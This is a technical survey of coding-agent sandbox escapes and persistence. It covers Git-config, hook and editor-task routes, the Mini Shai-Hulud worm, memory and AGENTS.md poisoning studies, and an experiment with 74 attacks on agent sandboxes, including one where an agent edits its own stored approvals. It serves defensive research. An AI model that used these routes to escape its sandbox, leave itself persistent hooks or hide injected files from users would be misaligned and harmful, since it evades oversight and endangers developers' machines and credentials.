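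Docker Desktop runs software in isolated containers and has broad access to the user's files. A sandbox limits what the agent's own process can do, but not what a service already running outside the sandbox, such as Docker Desktop, does at the agent's request. Protecting every settings file would not stop an agent from using such a service.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched their products, but in Pillar's own account only Cursor's maker and OpenAI shipped fixes. The third vendor, Google, makes the other two of the four products, Antigravity and Gemini CLI.

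### Support for another tool's settings

The Cursor hook flaw, CVE-2026-48124, involved hook files in Claude Code's format, which Cursor could also read. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) explains that the agent could create such a file from inside the sandbox. When the agent's turn ended, Cursor ran the command in the file on the host without the approval that a normal command would have needed. The demonstration only opened the calculator.

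NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 and lists 3.0.0 as the fixed version. According to the record, the file could come from a malicious project or from the agent, and the effect could persist from one turn to the next.

Cursor trusted `settings.local.json`, the personal settings file that Claude Code's sandbox had always protected, but that protection did not extend to Cursor users. Cohen thinks developers are prone to this mistake because they treat support for another tool's format as a minor convenience and focus their security rules on their own product's settings folder. Each time a program adds support for another tool's hooks, more files on the machine can start commands, and the makers of other sandboxes may not know about the change.

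Cohen recommends that Cursor ask for approval before running a hook from the workspace, and that the request show the command and the file it came from. Running hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands is a stronger measure because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a request carefully. However, hooks that need something outside the workspace would stop working.

### Git settings in Cursor and other agents

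Cursor had already fixed one route through Git before Pillar published its series. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records a sandbox escape through Git hooks. An agent under prompt injection could write a hook that would run outside the sandbox at the developer's next commit. According to PolicyLayer's *Cursor Sandbox Escape via Git Hooks*, Cursor 2.5 fixed this in February 2026 by restricting writes to Git's configuration inside the sandbox.

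Pillar later found that Git would accept settings from a location that Cursor's path rules did not recognise, and the sandbox did not protect that location until version 3.0.0. A rule based on file names works only if it covers every place where the program will look for the file. Pickle scanners have the same problem when they read a file differently from the loader.

*Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found eight flaws in how seven command-line agents use Git. When these agents started, they ran Git to check which files had changed, and Git ran a helper program named in the repository's settings. The helper ran outside the sandbox, and in Claude Code it ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Goose, Codex, Cursor and one of two routes in Claude Code had fixes by the time of publication,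 but four of the eight flaws were still open on 1 September 2026. The attack only works if the repository arrives with its Git settings intact, for example in an archive or on a shared drive, so an ordinary clone is not affected.

The editor Visual Studio Code had fixed the same problem in 2021. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, points out that this fix was more general than Claude Code's because the editor does not run Git until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code instead removed known dangerous settings each time it called Git, and a feature added later called Git without removing all of them. Waiting for the user's decision doesn't require a list of every risky setting, and it also protects new features as long as they wait too.

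### What a trust prompt covers

Many editors and agents ask whether the user trusts a project before they act on its settings. This prompt would have blocked the September flaws if it had appeared before the call to Git. But the question is difficult to answer because a project can start code through hooks, tasks, tool servers, environment variables and ordinary programs. Datadog Security Labs notes that a reviewer has to find every hiding place because an attacker needs only one. It recommends treating the decision to trust a project like a decision to run its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects on a disposable machine without important credentials.

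A user's decision to trust a project is less reliable when an agent can change the project afterwards. A user may inspect a clean repository, trust it, and then let an agent add a file that defines a task or hook. The project is still marked as trusted, although nobody has reviewed the new file.

Codex deals with part of this problem by asking the user to review hooks separately. Since version 0.129.0, it has hashed each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user has reviewed it. If the definition changes, the user must review it again. Hooks that an organisation manages centrally are exempt.

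The hash covers the hook's definition but not the script it may point to. If a user approves a hook that runs a test script in the workspace, the agent can later rewrite the script without changing the hook. The separate review also did not cover the tool server in Datadog's test, which started once the user had trusted the project as a whole. A fuller version would treat every setting that can start a program the same way, and either check the program itself or keep it where the agent can't write.

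### The dispute over responsibility

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities and praised their quality, but lowered their ratings because it considered the vulnerabilities difficult to exploit. According to Cohen and colleagues, Google reasoned that an attacker would have to trick the user or rely on the user trusting a repository that contained a prompt injection. The Next Web, citing the news site Neowin, reported that Google had patched neither vulnerability.

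As Google argues, these attacks work only if hostile text reaches the agent, the model follows it, and, in the case of the editor task, the editor then runs the task. It is reasonable to rate such a flaw below one that lets any stranger run code over the internet. The attacks have probably become harder as newer models resist more injections.

But a sandbox is supposed to limit the damage after a model has been misled, so the difficulty of misleading the model is a weak reason to leave a gap in the sandbox. A harmful file can appear even if the model has not been misled. If the sandbox lets any process in the workspace write an editor task, a compromised library can write one in a project that the user has good reason to trust. An agent could also write a harmful task by mistake.

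Pillar answers that agents routinely read material from strangers, including project descriptions, bug reports, libraries, logs and web pages. This is a good objection to using trust in a repository as the test. Cline's developers had good reason to trust their own repository, but anyone on GitHub could open an issue there that the agent would read.

In the Cursor hook demonstration, Cohen instructed the agent directly and argued that an attacker could hide the same instructions in a project document. The test shows what happens once an agent writes the file, but neither it nor Pillar's argument shows how often hidden instructions would make an agent do so. That depends on the model, its safeguards and the attacker's skill.

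SecurityWeek reports that Google also fixed a flaw in Antigravity's file search in late February 2026. Pillar had found the flaw, which an injection could trigger. So the need for an injection does not by itself explain why Google treated the July findings differently. The earlier flaw was a conventional programming error, in which the search failed to check its input properly. Running a project's task, by contrast, is an intended feature of the editor, and a fix may interfere with people who use it.

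The Docker finding drew an even wider range of responses. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) describes sending nearly the same report to three teams. Cursor rated the issue high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was not intended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to assign a CVE number. It said its current permission system blocks the connection to Docker unless the user explicitly allows it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

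OpenAI's answer reasonably defends the default settings, if the block works as described. It is less help to a user who allows the connection for ordinary development work without realising that this gives the agent a way out of the sandbox. The Gemini CLI team's answer shows only that a careful reader could have learned of the risk. Neither reply shows that the sandbox would contain an agent once the connection is available.

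The makers of a harness are better placed than its users to close most of these routes. They know which files their product reads, and can stop the agent from writing them or have the product ask before acting on a change. A user would have to know how the editor, Git, Python and the agent all interpret the same folder. But a harness maker can't fully control programs it didn't write. Cursor makes both the agent and the editor, so it could change both what the agent writes and how the editor acts on it. The makers of a command-line agent don't know which editor a user has open on the same folder, so they can only restrict what the agent writes or publish clear warnings.

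### Evidence of use in attacks

Pillar's seven findings and Manifold's are demonstrations by researchers. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, found no reports of anyone exploiting the September flaws as of 9 September, and none of the flaws was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. OpenCVE's entry for one of the Codex flaws, *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), also marks it as absent from that catalogue.

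Tenable lists an EPSS score of 0.00042 for CVE-2026-25725, which means an estimated chance of about 1 in 2,400 that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. This suggests the flaw was not an urgent threat to most users, but it doesn't rule out an attack that nobody noticed. A hook that runs at session start looks much like normal automation, and few users would think to report it.

Attackers have also supplied the same kinds of file themselves, in a project or through a package, without needing an agent to write them. Datadog cites Microsoft's account of a campaign called Contagious Interview, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project. This is direct evidence against the idea that people rarely trust a hostile repository, at least when the request appears to come from a possible employer.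 In another case, three malicious npm packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever the user reopened an affected project.

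## Files that bring an attack back after clean-up

A malicious package can add a hook to a project's settings. The harness runs that hook at the next session even if the user has deleted the package. To remove the attack, the user has to know what else the package wrote and where.

### What each file survives

Suppose a malicious package has run on a developer's machine and left something in five places. The table shows what remains after each of four common clean-up methods. A committed file is part of the project's history, which everyone who copies the repository receives.

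| What the package left | Closing the session | Restarting the machine | Removing the package | Replacing the project with a fresh copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A running program with no file to restart it | Often survives | Gone | Survives | Survives |
| Altered code in the package's own folder | Survives | Survives | Gone | Gone, unless the project installs the package again |
| A hook or editor task that nobody committed | Survives | Survives | Survives | Gone |
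| A committed hook or editor task | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A background service or agent memory in the home folder | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

A fresh clone includes committed Claude Code settings and VS Code tasks, along with anything malware has added to them, but leaves out Git's local settings and hooks.

### Mini Shai-Hulud

Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm, malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that the wider campaign began in September 2025, according to the incident-response company Sygnia. The worm runs when someone installs an infected npm package. It collects passwords and access tokens, publishes infected versions of the victim's own packages, and uses stolen GitHub tokens to commit files to the victim's repositories.

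The committed files include a Claude Code hook that restarts the worm when a session begins and a VS Code task that restarts it when someone opens the folder. According to Carlsen-Phelan's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, the worm then searches the disk for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code settings and infects those too. Removing the package therefore does not remove the infection, and a colleague who never installed the package can infect their own machine by opening the project.

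Malware wrote these files, not an agent acting on a prompt, and the worm did not need a language model. Claude Code and VS Code were only the trusted programs that read the files. The files would have worked the same way if an agent had written them, but the campaign is not evidence that agents write such files.

The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026) describes an April wave that used the same hook and editor task as the wave of 19 May 2026, which Carlsen-Phelan calls the first real supply-chain attack to persist through coding-agent sessions. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, cites an even earlier campaign that used the editor task in more than 1,900 public repositories.

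The May wave began with a stolen maintainer account that controlled the @antv charting libraries. Carlsen-Phelan counts about 323 infected packages and lists TanStack's packages among those affected earlier that month. Microsoft (2026) reports that GitHub removed 640 malicious packages and cancelled 61,274 npm tokens that could publish without a second login step. GitHub cancelled the tokens to stop this attack and similar ones, so the token count doesn't show how many victims there were. The more than 2,200 public repositories that the worm created under victims' accounts are a better sign of the damage, although one victim may have had several.

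The accounts of the May wave differ on which machines the program ran on. Microsoft says it stopped at once unless it was on a Linux machine in GitHub Actions, while Carlsen-Phelan describes infections on developers' computers, including Macs. They may have examined different versions. The committed files could have spread in either case, because a build job with a stolen GitHub token can write to a repository without infecting a developer's computer.

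Later variants used more files. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, someone published the worm's toolkit in May, and a variant called Miasma infected 32 packages on 1 June and another 57 on 3 June. Its next wave skipped package managers, so there was no infected package to remove. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* found that Miasma used seven configuration files, for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers.

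On 4 August, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a widely used storage library. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports that the worm committed five files to every branch (parallel version of a project) it could reach. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages in that wave.

### What responders advised

Carlsen-Phelan advises developers to check the Claude Code and VS Code folders in all their repositories, replace their credentials and look for background services that the worm installed. The check should include every branch, because OpenSourceMalware found that the worm could write to up to fifty in one repository. A developer who cleans only the main branch may bring the worm back by switching to another.

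For the August wave, Microsoft recommended treating any machine that had run an infected package's install script as potentially compromised. It advised using a clean machine to replace credentials, emptying package caches and rebuilding affected systems from trusted sources. Companies also need to check their own software. IntelFusions reports that some of Sygnia's clients had published infected packages and also used them internally, so a rebuilt system could start the infection again.

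The order of clean-up steps matters. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes a variant from 8 October with a background service that watches a stolen GitHub token and deletes the user's home folder if anyone revokes it. Responders usually revoke stolen tokens first, which in this case would destroy the user's files. It is safer to stop the service or shut down the machine first, but responders have to do this quickly because the thief can use the token until someone revokes it.

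Carlsen-Phelan notes that the hook runs without user confirmation. Trust prompts give little protection because most developers will have already trusted their own projects before the worm changes them.

### Instructions that the next session reads

Agents also use files of instructions in ordinary language. Project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex, set out a project's rules and conventions. Memories are notes about the user or earlier work, and skills are saved procedures for particular kinds of task.

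A model has no memory of earlier sessions unless the harness puts saved text into its context, the material the model works from. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Gemini CLI has a tool that adds memories to its instruction file and that Cline has one that creates rule files. In later sessions, both harnesses load the saved text into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session. Cline also reads rule files made for Cursor and Windsurf, so one file can affect several agents. Some harnesses, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, save no memories between tasks.

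Text that instructs the model is less certain to take effect than a hook. The harness runs a hook's command every time its event occurs, whereas a model may ignore, misread or refuse an instruction. Even if the model follows the instruction, the harness's permissions and sandbox still apply to what the agent does. However, a scanner that looks for commands will find none in a file of plain advice, and the advice can influence choices that no setting controls, such as which library to install.

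NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from April 2026, shows how a malicious library can plant an instruction file. NVIDIA's researchers wrote such a library for a small test project and asked Codex to change a greeting. During the build, the library created an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed that file, added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of its summary. The paper covers a single simulated scenario and gives no success rate. The effect occurred within one task and would have reached a later session only if the file had remained in the project.

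OpenAI received the report in July 2025 and concluded that the attack added little risk, because a malicious library can already run code. It planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment. That is true for a single task, but an instruction file can outlast the library that wrote it, so it should be checked separately during clean-up. NVIDIA recommends restricting who can change such files and sending an alert when they change unexpectedly.

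Attackers have also used memory files. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the security company Snyk on malicious skills that altered agents' memory files to persist. It also describes a Cisco demonstration in which an npm package changed Claude Code's global memory and added a hook. Together, these changes affected every project and survived restarts. Anthropic fixed that route in version 2.1.50.

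### What happens once the text is in the file

Gadgil and colleagues tested what agents do with harmful rules already in their files. They planted rules in a workspace built for a fictional software engineer. One rule required every new Python file to include code that exposed the user's SSH key. Another required an old version of a library with known vulnerabilities. The agent then received an ordinary programming task, an unrelated task in a new session, and a second programming task in a third session. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

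| Model and harness | Added the key code, first → second programming task | Key rule still in the files | Installed the old library, first → second programming task | Library rule still in the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 60% → 100% | 100% | 80% → 10% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 0% → 0% | 100% | 70% → 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 30% → 0% | 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% |
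| GPT-5.5, Codex | 0% → 0% | 20% | 80% → 10% | 100% |

Opus never added the key code. It warned the user but always left the rule in the file. This is reasonable for an agent that shouldn't edit a user's files without asking, but a weaker model may read the same rule in the next session. The two GPT models usually deleted the rule and sometimes wrote a safety rule in its place.

Haiku did worse the second time. The researchers attribute this to the first file, which already contained the key code, so adding the code again looked like normal practice in the project. Haiku and GPT-5.5 mostly skipped the second library installation because the library was already there, so the drop in installations is less encouraging than it appears.

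The exact rates are uncertain with only ten runs. In a separate test of just the first programming task, Haiku added the key code in 80% of runs rather than 60%. The difference between the two rules is clearer. Most of the models accepted an outdated library as a normal requirement, but the better ones recognised that code that reads a private key is dangerous.

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested a more general instruction, which had much less effect. The instruction files presented safety checks in C and C++ code as bad engineering. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two other models completed 36 tasks with and without these files. The researchers ran each result on an input known to crash the original faulty code.

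The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two versions was secure. It was the version written without the malicious file in 15 cases and the version written with it in the other 15. This looks like chance variation, but the team ran each task only once in each condition, so it could have missed a modest effect.

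These results are compatible with the findings on the old library. Installing a named version is one specific action, but an agent can accept the advice to leave out checks and still write code that withstands the test input.

The agents also differed in whether they told the user about the instruction file. Claude Code mentioned it in about two thirds of its final messages, whereas OpenCode's models mentioned it almost only in their reasoning. In 18 sessions a model identified the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the file in the final message in only four of them. Recognising the attack did not reliably improve security either. Compared with the runs without a file, security was worse in three of the 18 sessions and better in two.

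### How outside text gets into memory

Gadgil and colleagues planted their rules directly because their early attempts to make agents write such rules from outside material did not easily succeed. This step has worked better in studies of other agents and methods.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) hid harmful content in documents, emails, web pages and tool results across 3,240 test cases. They tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they checked whether the content had reached the agent's memory and then asked a related question in a new session.

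| Agent | Content reached memory | Of those, affected a later session |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Much of the gap arises because Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent searches it. The later question was always related to the planted content, so these rates don't apply to an arbitrary next session. In many cases the researchers also placed the content in the prompt, with a label marking it as external, instead of having the agent fetch it.

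The best filter for prompt injection detected 84% of these attacks when they had explicit signs, such as an order to remember something, but only 43% when they were written as plausible facts. A false network policy, for example, looks like a real one until someone checks where it came from.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code with attacks that also started from outside material. On its two measures, the attacks' average success rates were 73.7% and 55.5% for OpenClaw, and 66.9% and 81.7% for Claude Code. A defensive prompt greatly reduced the number of harmful instructions that reached memory but gave little protection against those already there. According to *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which worked from reconstructed system prompts, Claude's prompt warns that stored memories may be hostile, while ChatGPT's has no such explicit warning.

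### Bad habits that an agent records by itself

An agent can also save a harmful rule when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a download fails because of a certificate error, and the agent turns off the certificate check to make it work. If the agent then notes that downloads in this project need the check turned off, later sessions may keep turning it off even after someone has fixed the certificate. Agents that write their own skills are especially prone to this. Dash and colleagues point out that Hermes treats a step that ran without an error as validated and builds later versions of the skill around it.

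*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar process with a benchmark of 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user makes a doubtful claim in one chat. The researchers then delete the conversation but keep any files the agent saved, and ask three neutral questions in a new chat. They ran sixteen models in Hermes and OpenClaw. The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it had not.

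Part of this difference may arise because a model that readily agrees with a claim is also more likely to save it. The gap was still 28.4 percentage points among runs of the same task, and 25.3 among runs with the same model and harness. The saved note itself therefore probably has an effect, although the agents, not the researchers, chose which claims to save.

The notes often made the claims sound more certain. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a settled preference, a fact or a standard procedure, and in 25% it left out that the claim came from the user. This can turn a passing opinion into a standing rule. The benchmark covers claims about personal preferences and social questions, so it doesn't measure how often coding agents record unsafe technical habits.

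Newer models failed less often overall, but bad saved claims still raised their failure rate. For the latest generation in four model families, the rate was 16.8% without a saved claim and 40.8% with one. For their predecessors, the rates were 47.3% and 75.9%.

The researchers also tried to undo the effect in one model, MiniMax-M3. The table gives the failure rates for questions on the same subject as the claim:

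| Correction between the two chats | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| User tells the agent to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

After two requests to correct or delete the note, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the files, so it is worth checking the file after asking an agent to forget something. A strong instruction not to save, given before the agent wrote anything, worked about as well as two rounds of correction afterwards.

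### Whether agents have left themselves a way back

None of these incidents or experiments shows an agent deliberately leaving itself a route back. Malware wrote the hooks in Mini Shai-Hulud. In the memory studies, the researchers supplied the harmful text, and in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a simulated user made the claim. GPT-5.2 came closest to acting on its own initiative when it moved the rule about the old library into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. But Gadgil and colleagues found that it had not recognised the rule as malicious, so it was preserving someone else's instruction.

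The July 2026 breakout from OpenAI's evaluation doesn't settle the question either, because escaping is different from preparing to return.

A file alone would not prove that an agent meant to use it later. Investigators would have to rule out the user's request, injected text and compromised programs as explanations for the file, and then find evidence of the agent's intent. They would need the full session record, since an agent's final message may leave out things that appear in its reasoning.

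## What filesystem sandboxes stop and what they miss

A sandbox acts on the first step of the chain, the write. It restricts the running process, so its limits apply regardless of what the model intended or how the command is worded. How much it protects depends on which processes the harness's developers put inside the sandbox and which workspace files they make read-only.

### How each mechanism limits writes

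Landlock, one of two common mechanisms on Linux, is a feature of the kernel, the part of the operating system that handles every request to open a file. A program uses Landlock to limit its own file access, and that of everything it starts, to the folders it lists. Commey points out that Landlock can't exclude particular files inside an allowed folder. An agent that can write to a project can therefore also write to the settings files in it, unless the harness adds another safeguard.

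Bubblewrap builds a private view of the disk for each command. *Harness Engineering* reports that Codex starts with the whole disk read-only, then makes the workspace writable, then makes a few folders inside it read-only again. A command that tries to write to a read-only location gets an error, even if the user's account would normally allow the write.

Bubblewrap can't make a path read-only unless the path exists, so it couldn't protect Claude Code's settings file when that file was missing. On Linux, Anthropic now puts an empty read-only file at each missing protected path while a command runs, then removes it. If the session is killed before the file is removed, the file stays and Claude Code can no longer save permission choices there.

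Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, checks each operation against a set of rules. The rules can contain patterns, so they can protect a file that doesn't exist yet. Apple has deprecated the command that starts Seatbelt, but Commey notes that agent sandboxes on macOS still use it.

The same product can therefore protect different files on different systems. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a separate package that confines all of Claude Code with Seatbelt or Bubblewrap. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the macOS version checks every write as it happens, so it also protects a repository that the agent creates during the session. The Linux version lists the files to protect only once, at launch. It reliably covers the top level of the project and briefly searches for nested repositories, but it doesn't cover anything created later.

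A container gives the agent its own filesystem but shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a process escape to the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it isolates the agent more strongly, but it takes more work to set up. gVisor is a compromise that runs a container on a substitute kernel. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic uses it for Claude.ai.

Containers and virtual machines protect the host's start-up files well, because the agent can't see those files. But a coding agent needs the project, so users often give the container write access to the real project folder. Anthropic warns that the agent can still modify the code there. If the user opens that folder in an editor on the host, the editor reads the agent's files just as it would without a container.

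Deleting the container doesn't always remove everything. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an example Codex container that keeps the command history and Codex's configuration in persistent storage.

### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The file-editing tools follow permission rules instead. Hooks, local tool servers and language servers (programs that analyse code as someone edits it) also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar division in Codex, where tool servers, connected apps and browser control each have their own controls. Neither sandbox covers an editor extension that the user started separately.

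A product with both permission rules and a sandbox may still have gaps in its protection. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* classifies fifteen ways an agent could read a protected file in one research group's set-up. Both controls covered two of them, the sandbox alone covered seven, and the permission rules alone covered one. Neither covered the other five, which included reads by a hook and by a tool server. The classification rests mostly on documentation and reasoning. It concerns only reading, but hooks and tool servers can also write files, and the sandbox doesn't restrict those writes.

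One solution is to run the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The harness still needs to save its own settings, so Anthropic's instructions for the runtime include write access to Claude Code's settings folder in the user's home directory. Anthropic advises users to block the sensitive paths within that folder. Otherwise, a confined session could save a hook there that runs outside the sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally.

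Commands can also leave the sandbox through the approval system. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight coding agents and found that in one, a rule allowing a command also switched off the operating-system sandbox for that command. Claude Code has a documented link between approval rules and the sandbox, but it applies only to retries. If a sandboxed command fails, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. This usually requires the user's approval, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry.

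Users can also list commands that always run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic warns against broad entries, especially for programs that take their instructions from a file in the project, because the agent could write that file and then, in the same session, run the program with the user's full access.

### How current products compare

Sandboxes change quickly, so any comparison needs dates. Zhong and colleagues list Landlock as Codex's sandboxing mechanism on Linux, but by July 2026 Codex used Bubblewrap and kept Landlock only as a fallback.

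| Product | Sandbox around shell commands | Mechanism | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Optional, with retries outside it | Bubblewrap, Seatbelt | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Codex | On by default, with approved runs outside it | Bubblewrap, Seatbelt, a separate Windows sandbox | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Cursor | On by default, with reruns outside it | Landlock | Zhong and colleagues, September 2026 |
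| Copilot in VS Code | Optional | Bubblewrap | Zhong and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Optional | Docker | Zhong and colleagues, September 2026 |
| OpenHands | Available through containers or remote machines | Docker and others | *Harness Engineering*, July 2026 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Available, with a choice of mechanism | Docker, Singularity, Bubblewrap | *Harness Engineering*, July 2026 |
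| Hermes | None for commands run directly on the user's machine | Containers or remote machines instead | *Harness Engineering*, July 2026 |
| Pi | None built in | Optional extensions | *Harness Engineering*, July 2026 |
| OpenCode, Mistral Vibe, Aider, OpenClaw | None | None | *Harness Engineering*, July 2026 |

*Harness Engineering* lists more options for Gemini CLI in July 2026, including Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

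The products also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't work. If Bubblewrap is missing, for instance, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has chosen a setting that makes it exit instead. It has no sandbox on native Windows. Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen policy, which is safer for someone who assumes the sandbox is on. Codex's sandbox may not start inside a Docker container, in which case OpenAI advises users to switch it off and rely on the container.

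Claude Code and Codex also protect some files inside the workspace. Claude Code's list, as of October 2026, includes:

- its own settings, hooks, skills and tool-server definitions, both in the project and in the folders above it
- editor settings, Git hooks, Git settings and shell start-up files in the project
- files that would make Git treat the project folder itself as a repository's internal data
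- most of Claude Code's own folder in the user's home directory

Commands in the sandbox can't change these files even if the user has added a rule allowing it. The only way to lift the protection is to turn off filesystem isolation completely, and a project's own settings can't do that.

As of June 2026, Codex's default list is shorter. Codex makes the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only where they exist, and users can add others. Neither list can cover the source code, tests and build files that the agent is meant to edit. OpenAI warns that other tools or users may later run scripts and build steps outside the sandbox, and advises treating writes to them as sensitive.

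Some makers leave out a sandbox deliberately. Pi's developers argue that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This is a fair warning about how a sandbox is presented, but omitting the sandbox doesn't make unrestricted commands safer. The work involved is another reason, since *Harness Engineering* found that building a sandbox into a product takes thousands of lines of code. But size alone doesn't explain the choice, since Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and no operating-system sandbox of its own. Its developers put more work into detecting hostile text and dangerous commands.

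### An experiment with 74 attacks

In October 2026, Commey tested a stricter design called Zero-Trust Agent Cells. Commey assumed that an attacker controlled the model, the harness and all the code the agent ran, and might already have placed files in the project.

The design relies on a distinction between names and objects. A safeguard usually approves a name, such as a path or a command, but the computer acts on whatever that name leads to. For example, an agent may ask to read a file with a harmless name that is a link to a file of passwords.

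In Commey's design, the agent can't open project files, start programs or use the network directly. It has to send each request to a separate program called the broker, which works out which file, program or address the request would actually reach and checks that against the policy. The broker then refuses the request, carries it out or holds it for a person to review. An approval covers one request on one object, works only once and expires after ten minutes. Programs that the broker starts run in a second sandbox generated from the same policy.

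Commey ran the attacks on a Mac, using a small Python project with fake secrets. For each one, a program checked for evidence that the attack had succeeded, such as a secret in a server's log or a change to a file outside the project. All 74 attacks succeeded with no defence in place.

The experiment compared the new design with two simpler ones. The first was an allowlist of tools, commands and network addresses. The second added a sandbox to that allowlist, modelled on the sandboxes in current products. Sandboxed commands could read any file but write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and they had no network access.

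| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against the allowlist | Succeeded with the typical sandbox added | Succeeded against the new design | Held for review by the new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Handoff to another tool | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
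| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct action by the agent's process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **2** | **14** |

Both attacks that succeeded against the new design altered a secret and sent it to an address that the policy allowed. The broker searches outgoing data for known patterns, so it can miss an altered secret.

The total of 56 makes the typical sandbox look weaker than it is for ordinary use, because 21 of those successes are in the last three categories, where the attacker forged requests, misused approvals or acted directly through the agent's process. A sandbox around shell commands is not designed to stop such attacks. In the other four categories, 35 of 53 attacks succeeded against the typical sandbox, compared with 45 against the allowlist alone and two against the new design.

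The agent's process needs a sandbox too. When Commey removed that sandbox but kept the broker, all ten direct attacks succeeded. In one, the agent edited the stored approvals to approve its own commit.

### Why all eight handoffs passed the typical sandbox

The handoff attacks wrote only to the workspace, where a typical sandbox allows any write. They planted editor tasks, an agent hook, Git data and a replacement copy of Python. These files would cause harm only at the handoff.

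For the Git and Python attacks, the checking program simulated the developer's actions by running Git or the planted copy of Python outside the sandbox. The four editor tasks and the hook need an interactive editor, so for those five the program checked only that the harmful content was in the file the tool would read. The experiment therefore shows that the sandbox allowed all eight files, but a file was run in only three of the attacks.

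The new design blocked three of the handoffs and held five for review. The broker held the agent's requests to write protected files, but a Python script's attempts to write them failed because programs started by the broker cannot request approval.

This protection comes mainly from the default policy's 26 rules, which cover likely passwords and keys as well as files that other tools run or read as instructions. The three blocked handoffs succeeded when Commey removed the rules from the sandbox around programs, and the other five succeeded when he instead removed the approval step. A typical sandbox with a similar list would probably stop many of the same writes. Claude Code's protected paths already include editor tasks and agent hooks, so it would be wrong to conclude that all eight attacks would work against every current product.

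This list needs upkeep, as any such list does. Commey's rules detect Python environments and Git data by the files that other tools use to recognise them, so giving a folder an unusual name doesn't avoid the rules. But he acknowledges that no rule can determine whether an edit to a test or build file is harmful, so someone has to review the change.

### Replays of ten disclosed incidents

The 74 attacks include replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents from 2025 and 2026. The allowlist alone stopped none of these ten. The typical sandbox stopped four, and the new design blocked seven and held the other three for review.

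| What the incident used | Affected agents | Typical sandbox | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Read-only" commands with other effects | Claude Code | Blocked | Blocked |
| A Git command approved in advance | Codex | Succeeded | Blocked |
| A Git repository nested in the project | Copilot CLI | Blocked | Held |
| A helper program named in Git settings | Seven agents | Blocked | Blocked |
| Git settings in an unexpected place | Cursor | Succeeded | Blocked |
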